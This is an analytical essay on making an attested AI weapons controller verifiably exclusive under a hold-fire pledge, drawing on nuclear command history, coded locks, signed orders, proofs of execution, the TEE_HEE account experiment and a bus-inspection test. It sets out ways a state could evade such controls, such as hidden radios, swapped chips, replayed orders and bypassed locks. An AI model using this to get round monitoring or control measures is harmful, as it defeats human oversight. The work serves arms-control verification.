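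The public knew little of this. In a 1993 article on Perimeter that also covered the American arrangements, Blair wrote that most people believed the military could not physically launch a nuclear attack without codes from the president, when in fact it held all the codes it needed. Blair dated pre-delegation from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed it was still in effect. The National Security Archive first asked for Eisenhower's instructions in 1993. A declassification panel released them in April 2001, more than 41 years after Eisenhower approved them, and the National Security Archive (2001) published them the following month.

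A Soviet inspector at an American bomber base in 1960 would probably have seen no sign of the second procedure, because it required no extra aircraft or radios. The Joint Chiefs' two sets of instructions were nine and eleven pages long. Perimeter, by contrast, had rockets that foreign sensors could track.

The comparison is only partly apt. The United States had not promised the Soviet Union that only the president could order a nuclear strike, so pre-delegation broke no agreement. The declassified conditions are also for retaliation, much like the hold-fire rule, although a neighbor relying on that rule would object that a general, not the disclosed code, was judging whether an attack had happened. The American commanders could also carry out their instructions. If weapons accepted only orders signed by the attested controller, a state could still write such instructions, but its commanders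 could not carry them out.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain publicly acknowledges that it has a fallback but keeps the instructions secret. Each incoming prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter may order retaliation or forbid it.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, use the letters as an example of a self-executing strategy, meaning one that carries itself out after its author can no longer change it. They have to assume that the commanders comply, which is a large assumption for a verifier because only the crew's obedience ensures that a letter is carried out.

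The letters show that a state can declare an override path without disclosing the rule that governs it. A neighbor knows that the submarines may act without the government, and it can roughly bound the force involved by estimating how many missiles they carry. But it doesn't know whether the submarines would launch them.

Landis and Schwartzbach use an invented story to show why the letter's secrecy is useful. In the story, the enemy's spies are certain to learn the letter's contents, and the enemy has ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would therefore bring on an attack, while one forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable. The enemy has the advantage because it committed first and can react to what the letter says. A state that gives a rival its fire-control code exposes itself to similar pressure.

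A state with such letters might keep their instructions secret but disclose when a commander may open one. A neighbor that fears a surprise attack mainly wants to know that no letter applies until someone has attacked the state, so knowing the condition for opening one may be enough. The neighbor would still have to trust the commander not to open the letter early.

### Backup communications and old equipment

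Military planners expect to lose communications in a war. Many forces, including the US Army, use a scheme called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), which lists four ways to send an important kind of message in the order a unit should try them. A missile battery might have a satellite link, followed by a ground radio network, a long-range shortwave radio, and finally a courier. A good plan avoids routes that would fail together, for instance because they share a relay station or a power supply.

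A state has a strong reason to keep all four routes. If each has a 20 percent chance of failing in a battle, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent. With only one route, the state would have a 20 percent chance of being cut off from its forces.

A state may be able to keep its human and legacy override paths and still give the attested AI exclusive control, depending on which orders its weapons and crews accept. If a launcher obeys only orders with the AI's digital signature, the state can send a signed order by satellite, radio or courier without letting anyone else command the launcher. A route breaks exclusive control when it can carry a valid order from another source. Spoken orders are the hardest to secure, because a crew typically checks them by comparing a short code with one on a sealed card, and anyone with the right codes can give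 an order that the crew will accept as valid.

Old equipment causes similar trouble. A radio from the 1980s probably can't check a modern digital signature, yet forces keep such radios as backups because they are simple and don't depend on newer networks. Old equipment can also stay in service for decades. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that a system coordinating American nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The United States can also launch its Minuteman missiles by radio from aircraft if an attack destroys the underground launch centers. That path is public, so it would be easy to declare.

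Forgotten paths are more of a problem. An army may not have a full list of the receivers and cables it has installed over 50 years, so a state that sincerely tried to declare everything could leave some out. If inspectors later found an undeclared receiver in a launcher, the neighbor could not easily tell negligence from cheating. The state would do well to search its own forces before signing, and to agree on a grace period for adding old equipment to the declaration without penalty.

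The state can remove each path it finds, rebuild it to accept only the controller's signed orders, or declare it. Removing a path makes the force easier to cut off from command. Rebuilding it costs money and may spoil the simplicity that made the equipment a good backup. Declaring it costs little but reveals to a possible enemy which frequencies to jam.

### What governments have promised about human control

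A state that could remove every human path might have promised not to. The US Defense Department first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, and the current text took effect on January 25, 2023. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. When the 2023 version came out, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

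The 2023 wording should be read as provisional because an update is due. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that ordered the update within 90 days (by September 3) and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

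Congress may go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10, 2026 that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, have some method of intervention or termination, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

On November 16, 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement did not define human control or include a way to check it.

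In the latest UN decision, on November 21, 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This stopped short of launching negotiations on a rulebook, which seven countries had proposed. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules could be legally binding or optional. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

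The countries have some agreed material to start from. A group of government experts adopted a set of elements by consensus on September 4, and its chair told a preparatory meeting that the elements require human judgment and control, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms of control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing.

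The September 1 draft, from a few days earlier, was more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that the draft's paragraph on human control included an assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate the system. Given Austria's complaint, the adopted text may have dropped one or both.

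These texts ask for several different human powers, and some conflict with the hold-fire commitment far more than others.

| Human power | Where it appears | Kind of path | Effect on a promise to hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the system down or stop an attack | UN draft of September 1; Senate draft | Blocking | None, if the weapons stay inactive afterward |
| Change targets or mission | UN draft of September 1 | Firing, if a person can choose a new target and order an attack | Breaks the promise unless the hold-fire condition still applies |
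| Take manual control after a failure | Senate draft | Firing, if the operator can release weapons | Breaks exclusive control |
| Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Biden–Xi statement; Senate draft | Firing | Depends on whether the controller may refuse |

The nuclear case depends on how the state designs the controller. An AI that can decide to launch violates the Senate draft and goes against the Biden–Xi statement. If a human has to decide and the AI can only refuse, the AI cannot start a nuclear war on its own. It is debatable whether humans then control the decision to use the weapons, because the AI can block a launch they order, though they can always decide against one. Neither Biden nor Xi has had to say which of these two powers, to launch or to hold back, they meant by human control.

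### The objection to an AI that nobody can overrule

Critics would say, with good reason, that an AI no human can override is unsafe. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a system that selects a target because its sensors are faulty, and whose operator cannot override it in time. They also imagine an AI on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The hold-fire code could make the same mistake, since its central task is to recognize an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

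The arrangement may also be unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A commander who cannot stop the controller cannot personally cancel or suspend its attacks. Defenders of the system might answer that the AI could make the check itself, but no treaty yet settles whether that is enough.

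Most of this objection concerns the power to stop an attack, which is only a blocking path. A state that has promised to hold fire could answer the objection by giving every battery commander a switch that disables the launchers.

The objection is harder to meet when the AI wrongly holds fire. Suppose the neighbor attacks and the controller fails to recognize the attack. The state then has working missiles and no way to use them. Few governments would accept this risk, and generals would have a strong motive to install an unofficial override path. An absolute ban on human firing orders could therefore produce the hidden controller that the neighbor fears.

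### Writing the override into the disclosed code

One reply is to make the override part of the disclosed procedure. The neighbor would see the exact conditions under which people can overrule the hold-fire rule, and attestation would show that the controller is running that version. It might work like this:

1. Five officials each hold a cryptographic key. At least three must sign a request to release a named group of launchers.
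2. The controller checks the signatures and enters the request in a log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can delete an entry without leaving a mismatch.
3. The controller signs the entry and sends it to the neighbor.
4. A countdown begins, say of 24 hours. Any one of the five can cancel the request during that time.
5. If nobody cancels, the controller lets the launchers fire.

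An order to stop firing would need one signature and no countdown. Every firing order still passes through the attested controller, so control over firing remains exclusive in the strict sense. But the state originally promised that its weapons would hold fire unless someone attacked its territory, and now it promises only that they will hold fire unless someone attacks or three officials want to fire and wait a day. Code was attractive because its goals stay the same when governments change, and the override reduces that stability.

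What the neighbor gets in exchange is warning, and its value depends on the length of the delay. Let W be the time that the neighbor needs to protect itself, by moving aircraft or sending submarines to sea. Let S be the time that the state can afford to wait if the controller has failed to recognize a real attack. A delay D satisfies both sides only if

W ≤ D ≤ S.

For missiles in fixed silos, S may be less than half an hour, because an incoming strike could destroy them. Neighbors can do little in that time. For missiles on submarines, which can survive a first strike, S could be several days. The declared override therefore suits forces that can wait. A state whose weapons are vulnerable may find no delay that is both short enough for its own safety and long enough for its neighbors to respond.

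Requiring three signatures protects against one reckless official only if the key-holders are independent. The controller can verify three signatures, but not whether they came from three people who agreed or from one person who had collected three keys from a safe. A president who appoints all five officials may also be able to command them. The state could give keys to people who don't answer to the president, such as a judge or an opposition leader, but the neighbor would have to believe that these people were free to refuse. Giving the neighbor a key would be a form of dual-key custody, which has its own difficulties.

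The inspected state owns the cables that carry the log out of the building, so it could start an override, block the message and fire a day later without warning. The code could require a signed receipt from the neighbor before the countdown starts, but then the neighbor could prevent any override by refusing to answer, or by cutting the line before it attacks. Alternatively, the controller could send a signed message every hour to confirm that no override is under way, and the neighbor could treat a missing message as the start of the countdown. This needs no receipt, but a broken cable would cause a false alarm, so the two states would want several independent lines and an agreed way to ask what had happened.

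The countdown also needs a clock that the state can't speed up. If the controller gets the time from its host computer, the state could make it count 24 hours in a few minutes. Hardware with a protected clock would help, as would signed time signals from several countries, provided the controller has a rule for what to do when the signals stop.

An override in the controller's code is useless if the controller fails. The Senate draft calls for manual control in case of failures, so at least part of that control has to work without the failed software. A state that wants manual control must settle for declaring every control path and make the manual one slow and visible. For example, it could build launchers that fire by hand only after technicians install a large part. It could store those parts at a depot a day's drive away, where the neighbor's inspectors can watch the gate.

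## Making weapons obey only the attested system

A neighbor that searches a whole country for hidden controllers can never be sure it has found them all. Weapons are easier to count. If every launcher accepts orders only from the attested controller, neither a hidden computer nor a general's telephone call can control the launchers. The state could therefore leave its other computers and radios as they are and modify only the weapons.

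The United States tried something similar in Europe from the late 1950s, when it placed nuclear missiles with allies and wanted to be sure that the allies could not fire them alone.

### Two keys for one missile

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear warheads, but NATO wanted missiles that could fire at short notice. The compromise for the Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey was dual-key custody. The ally owned and operated the missile, the United States owned the warhead, and an officer from each country had to turn a key to launch the missile.

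Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons, doubted that this counted as custody. Around 1960, James Ramey, a member of its staff, argued in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had joint custody at most, because the American warhead was already on a foreign missile. Two years earlier, the Defense Department had told Congress that it would keep the nuclear parts separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. The committee officially learned about the two keys only after it asked.

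Members of the committee toured the NATO bases in late 1960 and judged the controls inadequate, according to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*. The American commander in Paris relied on commercial telephone lines to control warheads in Italy and elsewhere. In one much-repeated story from the trip, a nuclear-armed plane stood ready at a German airfield with a German pilot in the cockpit and an 18-year-old American sentry beside it. The sentry said that if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

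At a closed hearing in September 1962, the chairman, Chet Holifield, called the American role "token custody" and worried that rebel officers in an unstable country might seize the weapons (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). In March of that year, a British minister had publicly assured Parliament that the warheads remained in the "constant physical custody" of American detachments, according to Hansard (1962), the parliamentary record. The minister's statement may have been literally true, since a lone sentry is a kind of physical custody. A neighbor that receives a similar assurance would need to ask what the custody consists of.

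Dual keys would not suit the hold-fire commitment if the neighbor held one of them, because the neighbor could veto any launch, including retaliation for its own attack. Britain and Italy could share keys with the United States because all three feared the same enemy. The attested controller could replace the second officer, turning its key only when the hold-fire condition is met. That would remove the veto but not the weakness that Ramey and Holifield saw, because the people whom the second key is supposed to restrain would still hold the complete weapon.

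### Coded locks

Agnew's remedy was an electronic lock inside the weapon. The device became known as a permissive action link, and it keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. By May 1962 President Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). On June 6 he ordered locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied troops held them. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

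- stop a single deranged person;
- meet the legal and political requirement that the United States control the weapons;
- stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
- make the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seizes them.

Wiesner thought that only a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock could fully achieve the last aim. The hold-fire commitment requires something very similar, because the inspected state, like a foreign power that has seized the weapons, can work on them for as long as it wants.

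Under the 1962 plan, bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened only with a preset number. This lock could not be fitted quickly to some bombs, so technicians would instead put an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch nuclear shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. Congress was asked for $23.3 million to fund the plan.

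Several kinds of weapon had no locks. Wiesner had none to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry, because of its size and because troops might carry it close to the front. The Joint Committee and the Joint Chiefs of Staff both resisted locks on weapons that were entirely under American control. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the closed hearing that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code. The Navy's submarine missiles had no such locks for decades and relied on procedures involving much of the crew. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks, and the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without Kennedy's permission.

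The program sped up after the crisis. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 order that gave the locks the highest national priority and an August 1963 document on a lock for the Minuteman missile. Even so, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981.

The closest modern equivalent of the Davy Crockett is probably the small armed drone. It is light, often out of contact, and used by front-line troops who will resent anything that stops it from working. A state that began with large missiles in fixed launchers would be starting with the easy case, as the Americans did.

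A coded lock is also weak because people can copy the code. Wiesner pointed out that the president could release the codes to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the old system's readiness along with its risks. Blair, the former launch officer who described Perimeter, has said that for years the unlock code at American missile silos was a row of zeros, though the Air Force disputes this. An inspector examining the lock could not have found out who knew the code.

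Weapons designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock. Technicians could have wired around the earliest locks, so designers buried later ones deep in the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if someone entered too many wrong codes or pierced its casing. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, quotes a designer who wanted bypassing one to be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". These protections may well stop a thief, but they do not stop the government that owns the weapon, because the factory that installed the lock can take the weapon apart and rebuild it without one.

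### Orders that only the controller can sign

Bellovin also mentions a claim that Kennedy's order led the National Security Agency to invent public-key cryptography. Whether or not that is true, public-key cryptography solves the problem of the copied number. It uses a private key to sign messages and a mathematically linked public key that can check signatures but not produce them. A launcher that holds only the public key contains nothing a crew could use to give orders.

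The whole arrangement might work like this:

1. The attested controller generates a pair of keys inside its trusted execution environment. The private key never leaves, and the neighbor confirms this by reading the disclosed code and checking that no part of it can export the key.
2. The controller answers the neighbor's challenge with an attestation report that includes a fingerprint of the public key, which ties the key to a machine running the disclosed code.
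3. Technicians write the public key into each launcher while the neighbor's inspectors watch. They use memory that accepts data only once, so nobody can overwrite the key later.
4. To fire, the controller composes an order m = (launcher number, action, target, counter, expiry time) and signs it with the private key.
5. The launcher closes its firing circuit only if the signature matches the public key, the launcher number is its own, the counter is higher than in the last order it accepted, and the order has not expired.
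6. The launcher sends back proof that it ran this check.

The counter and the expiry time are needed because the state owns the cables. The state could otherwise record a genuine order and send it again, or hold an order back and deliver it later. Suppose a false alarm leads the controller to sign an order to fire, and the state's officers realize the mistake and stop the message before it reaches the launcher. They were right to stop it, but they now have a valid firing order that they could deliver a year later. The expiry time prevents this, provided the launcher has a clock that its owner can't turn back.

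A state that builds five declared controllers, so that one strike can't disarm it, would give each its own private key and put all five public keys in every launcher. It must then decide how many signatures a launcher needs to fire. Suppose each controller has an independent 30 percent chance of being lost in an attack. If one signature is enough, the state can still fire with a probability of 1 − 0.3^5, or about 99.8 percent, but anyone who extracts a single private key can command every launcher. If a launcher needs three signatures, a cheat has to extract three keys, but the probability that the state can still fire drops to about 84 percent. This is another case of the always/never dilemma. Requiring three signatures may also add less protection than it seems to, because controllers built with the same chip probably share its flaws.

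Over a service life of several decades, the state will also need to repair the code and replace keys. Anyone who can install a new public key can make a launcher obey a new controller, so the procedure for changing keys is a firing path. The state could design the launcher to accept a new key only if both the old controller and the neighbor have signed it. The neighbor could then veto changes to the rule, but not a launch that the existing rule allows. A government might accept this much more readily than a dual key. It would still be taking a risk, because the neighbor could find an input that stops the controller from firing and then refuse to approve the repair.

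The two sides would also have to agree on the signature method. A state that chose it alone might know how to forge signatures, and could then fire its weapons without using the controller. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They recommend that rivals design such components together and justify every choice to each other, which makes a hidden weakness harder to insert.

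### Proving that the launcher ran the check

The launcher could attest its own software, as the controller does, but this is not enough, because attestation of this kind shows only what is in memory, and code can sit in memory without ever running. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) lists what can go wrong. The attested code may never start, or something may interrupt it before it finishes. Malicious software elsewhere in the device may change the code briefly and restore it before the next measurement. And nothing connects the device's output to the code that should have produced it. A launcher could therefore attest a correct signature check every morning and still fire through a different routine that never calls it.

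The system now known as APEX produces a proof of execution, which is evidence that a particular piece of code ran to the end and produced a particular result. It is built for very simple processors, like those in sensors and motors, with a few tens of kilobytes of memory, so something like it could plausibly fit inside a launcher or a drone.

APEX adds a small hardware circuit that watches the processor and controls a single bit called EXEC, which no software can change. A later survey, De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*, gives the conditions under which the circuit sets the bit to 1:

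- The code runs from its first instruction to its last without interruption.
- Nobody changes the code or its output between the run and the measurement.
- While the code runs, no other software or device writes to the working memory.

The processor then signs a report covering the EXEC bit, the code, the output and the verifier's fresh challenge. For a launcher, the code would be the signature check and the output would be "accept" or "reject". The designers used automated logical tools to prove that the circuit meets its specification. The circuit added about 2 percent to the processor's registers and 12 percent to its basic logic units, so the extra hardware is not a serious objection.

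The survey also describes additions that close other gaps. RATA records when the program memory last changed, so a state could not load cheating software on Monday and restore the approved version before Friday's check without leaving a trace. It takes about 50 milliseconds on a small processor that needs a full second to measure its whole program. Tiny-CFA logs the path that execution took through the code, which reveals whether an attacker made approved instructions run in the wrong order. DIALED also logs the inputs, so a verifier can repeat the whole computation on its own machine. The neighbor could use this log to check the order and signature that the launcher received and confirm that "reject" was the right answer.

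APEX's ban on interruptions is awkward in a weapon, whose processor may also have to read sensors and steer at precise moments. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) removes the ban with a system called PEARTS, which runs alongside an unmodified version of FreeRTOS, an ordinary operating system for small devices. A protected section of the processor lets other tasks interrupt the code but detects any attempt to alter its instructions, its data or the point where it resumes. The final report also shows where each interruption occurred and how long it lasted, because software that can't forge a result may still be able to delay it, for example by pausing the check on an order to stop firing until the missile has launched.

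The neighbor could use these proofs to test the lock, perhaps by sending each launcher an order with a bad signature every day and receiving proof that the check ran and rejected it. This would be good evidence that the lock works, but it wouldn't show that nothing else is connected to the firing circuit. If a second radio were wired to the circuit, the proofs would look the same, and inspectors would have to open the launcher to find the wire. A proof from a real launch would have almost no value to the neighbor because it would arrive while the missile was in the air.

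All this work is meant to protect a device's owner from malicious software. The 2024 survey by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues sets aside attackers who physically alter the hardware, and suggests other defenses against them, such as controlling who can get near the device. But here the inspected state decides who gets near the launcher. The controller has the same problem, because people with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments.

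Encrypting something that the missile needs, such as its guidance data, would protect against a thief who bypassed the check, but not against the state. The controller would send the decryption key with each firing order, and without the key the missile couldn't steer. The state wrote the guidance data, so it could keep an unencrypted copy.

### TEE_HEE, a program that owned its account

A small civilian experiment tried to show that a program had sole control of something of value. In October 2024 people from Nous Research, an AI developer, and the cryptocurrency group Teleport/Flashbots released TEE_HEE, an AI program with its own account on the social network X. Followers of such accounts can't normally tell whether a person is writing the posts. The builders wanted to prove that they could not post to the account themselves.

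The program ran in a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor and started with the account's existing login details. It opened a web browser inside the protected environment, logged in, and reset the password. It then produced an attestation report that included the account's name. Because the published code creates this report only after resetting the password, anyone who checked the report against the code could conclude that the program had taken over that account. The program then posted from the account every 30 minutes.

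The builders had to deal with each way into the account separately, and they left some open. Most have a military counterpart:

| Way to control the account | What the builders did | Military counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The program generated a new one that never left the protected environment | The controller's signing key |
| Password reset by email | The program took over an email account that had no recovery option | The procedure for installing a new key in a launcher |
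| Linked phone number | The program deleted it | An emergency telephone or radio channel for restoring someone's authority over a launcher |
| Connected apps | The program disconnected them | Maintenance computers that already have permission to command a launcher |
| Open logins | The program ended them | Launchers that a crew has already unlocked |
| X itself | Left open | The manufacturer or military unit that controls the launcher's own software |
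| Power supply | Left open | The controller's power switch |
| OpenRouter, an outside service that ran the language model | Left open, and the builders said that they trusted it | An unattested data center that runs the AI or prepares its target data |
| Return of the login details to the builders after seven days | Written into the code on purpose | An expiry date, after which officers can command the launchers again |

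The power supply matters least because it is a blocking path. Someone who cuts the power can stop the system from issuing orders but can't use it to issue their own.

The outside model provider is a bigger gap than it may appear. The program had the password, but it posted what a language model on somebody else's computers produced. If a person at the provider had typed the replies, the attestation report would have been the same. A military controller that relied on an unattested data center to determine whether an attack had begun would have the same flaw, since it would sign every order but the decisions would come from the data center. The state could avoid this by running the whole AI inside protected hardware, such as the sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would contain the AI chip and its memory as well as the security processor. They noted that existing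 protections for AI chips did not then cover a model spread across several chips.

X could also have suspended the account, posted from it or given it to someone else, and the builders could not have prevented this, because the account is only an entry in X's database. They suggested that platforms run their own login systems in hardware that outsiders can check, which corresponds to attesting the launcher as well as the controller. They did not discuss the company that hosted the email account, whose staff could presumably have read a password-reset message.

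The seven-day limit was a safety measure that let the builders recover the account or pass it to another AI. It was in the published code, so it deceived nobody. A neighbor could accept a similar expiry date if the launchers stayed locked for long enough and the neighbor had time to prepare before they unlocked.

The program also had a cryptocurrency wallet, and the builders found it easy to give the program exclusive control of it. The program generated the private key itself, and the Ethereum network moves the wallet's money only when it receives an order signed with that key. There was no password to reset and no company with its own access. A state that builds new launchers to accept signed orders is trying to give them a single way in, like the wallet's. Adapting old launchers is harder, because the state must find and close all the other ways in, as the program had to with its account.

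The wallet comparison is imperfect because only one computer checks a launcher's orders, and the inspected state owns it. If the state altered that computer, it could defeat the check. A thief who altered one computer on the Ethereum network would gain nothing, because thousands of others with different owners check every transaction.

The account comparison is also too favorable. X gives each user a settings page showing the linked phone number, connected apps and open logins, so the builders could work through a list that X had made. A missile launcher has no such independent list, only wiring diagrams from the state that made it, which can omit connections. The experiment also lasted a week and had very little at stake, so it is weak evidence about what a determined government could get around.

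### Replacing the chip

Even if the keys and proofs all work and the launcher's check runs on a sealed, trustworthy chip, the state can still replace the chip with one that accepts any order. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to prevent such a swap in wartime. They also ask how rivals could confirm that the chip was built in correctly without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

Tamper protection solves neither problem. When someone opens the sealed enclosure designed by Petrie and colleagues, it wipes the chip's keys and can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip for good. This stops the state from altering the chip, but a state that is replacing the chip doesn't need to open the enclosure or keep the old chip working.

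The state might even keep the old chip working by moving it, still sealed, to a laboratory bench and feeding it simulated launcher signals. The chip would keep answering the neighbor's daily challenges correctly while the replacement ran the real launcher. Aarne and Petrie point out that it is hard for a civilian chip to determine whether it is controlling a drone. A chip in a launcher would have the same difficulty, and timing its replies from a distance would probably not reveal a move to the next building.

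Designers of permissive action links dealt with removal by making it ruin the weapon. A modern version could cast the chip into the rocket motor's igniter, so that cutting it out destroys the igniter. Alternatively, the igniter and each steering motor could contain a small processor that acts only on commands signed by the original chip, so a cheat would have to replace every processor. Either method slows honest repairs as well as swaps, and the state could lose a missile if its chip failed. The state could also shorten the delay to a swap by manufacturing the replacement parts years in advance and storing them next to the launchers.

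A determined owner can probably replace anything, so the useful measure is how long replacement takes. The number of launchers the state can free before the neighbor reacts is roughly the number it can free per day multiplied by the days the neighbor needs to notice and respond. If a swap takes six hours and ten teams work around the clock, they can free 40 launchers a day. A force of 200 would be free in five days, and weekly inspectors could miss the whole operation. If a swap takes a week in a special workshop with room for four launchers, the state would have only four free launchers by the next visit. Slow replacement would therefore support bounded residual control, though not exclusive control.

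The neighbor also needs to know that the right chips went into the weapons at the start. For AI chips in data centers, Aarne and Petrie suggest picking about one finished device in a thousand at random and examining it closely. If each device has a chance p of selection, the chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At one in a thousand, inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad chips, which may be enough to deter someone who needs thousands of chips to train an AI. But a surprise attack might need only 20 missiles, and the same sampling would have only a 2 percent chance of catching any of 20 bad chips. To raise that chance to 90 percent, inspectors would have to examine about one chip in nine, and some of the most thorough examinations destroy the chip.

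The neighbor would find it hard to establish how long it takes to swap the chips. The state could perform a swap in front of inspectors, but its technicians might work slowly on purpose or leave out a quicker method they had practiced in private. The neighbor would learn more by choosing a few launchers at random and having its own engineers try to replace the chips as fast as they could. But those engineers would have to study the launcher's electronics closely, which would teach them a good deal about how to jam it.

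## Inspecting a weapon for a second control path

Cryptographic proofs can't reveal a second radio wired to a launcher's motor, so someone has to open the launcher and look. No state is known to have let a rival do this. The closest public example is a test of two city buses, whose owner wanted to find out whether the manufacturer could also control them.

### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, has more than 100 electric buses from the Chinese maker Yutong. In the summer of 2025 it took a new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a mountain, where rock blocked outside signals. A photo caption in Newsday places the test in Sandvika, near Oslo, on August 14. Engineers took both buses apart, according to MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks*. They wanted to know whether the cameras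 could send pictures abroad and whether a manufacturer could interfere with a bus remotely.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection and that the VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely, so Ruter took little further interest in that bus. Yutong, however, could access its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults, and the same link led to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report that this had ever happened, and it said nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025).

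The link on the bus was a blocking path. A similar link to a missile launcher would be more dangerous. Anyone who can replace the launcher's software may be able to change which orders it accepts, which would make the update channel a firing path.

The Yutong bus was easy to isolate because its systems were only loosely integrated. Ruter found a single connection between the outside world and the bus's critical functions, so closing that connection would shut the maker out. Ruter also began work on ways to delay incoming signals and examine updates before they reached the bus.

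Yutong denied that it could interfere with driving. It said that only the driver controls the accelerator, steering and brakes, and that customers must approve every update, according to *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'* in the German trade publication Nahverkehrspraxis. A British inquiry nevertheless agreed with Ruter in January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

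Bus-News reported that removing the SIM card would immediately disconnect the bus, and Yutong said much the same. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) corrected this in *ITS Norway mener* in September. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, the project behind the test. The testers had never demonstrated removing the card and had only suggested isolating the communication module that holds it. Signals can also enter a modern vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a supplier can hide an electronic SIM inside a microchip.

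Breivik and Tjomsland were describing connected vehicles in general, so their correction doesn't mean that the Yutong bus had a second link. But it makes Ruter's finding of a single connection less certain, even though the engineers had taken the whole bus apart. More tests were due in the fall of 2026. *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper from Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet), treats remote access as a weakness of modern buses from any country and says that too little is known to judge technical fixes.

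EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that in a Danish review of the same problem, the consulting firm EY worked from questionnaires and documents, without inspecting a bus, and gave Yutong a score of 100 percent for software updates. A neighboring state that checked a declaration of control paths only on paper could get an equally reassuring result.

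### When the owner is hiding the path

Ruter had advantages that inspectors of a foreign weapon would lack. It owned the bus, had no reason to hide the design from its own engineers, and could take as long as it liked. The manufacturer it suspected was in China and, according to Nahverkehrspraxis, had no part in the test. A state under inspection has built the launcher, guards it, and can negotiate over which panels the inspectors may open. If it knew which launcher they would choose, it could remove a hidden radio the night before and put it back afterward.

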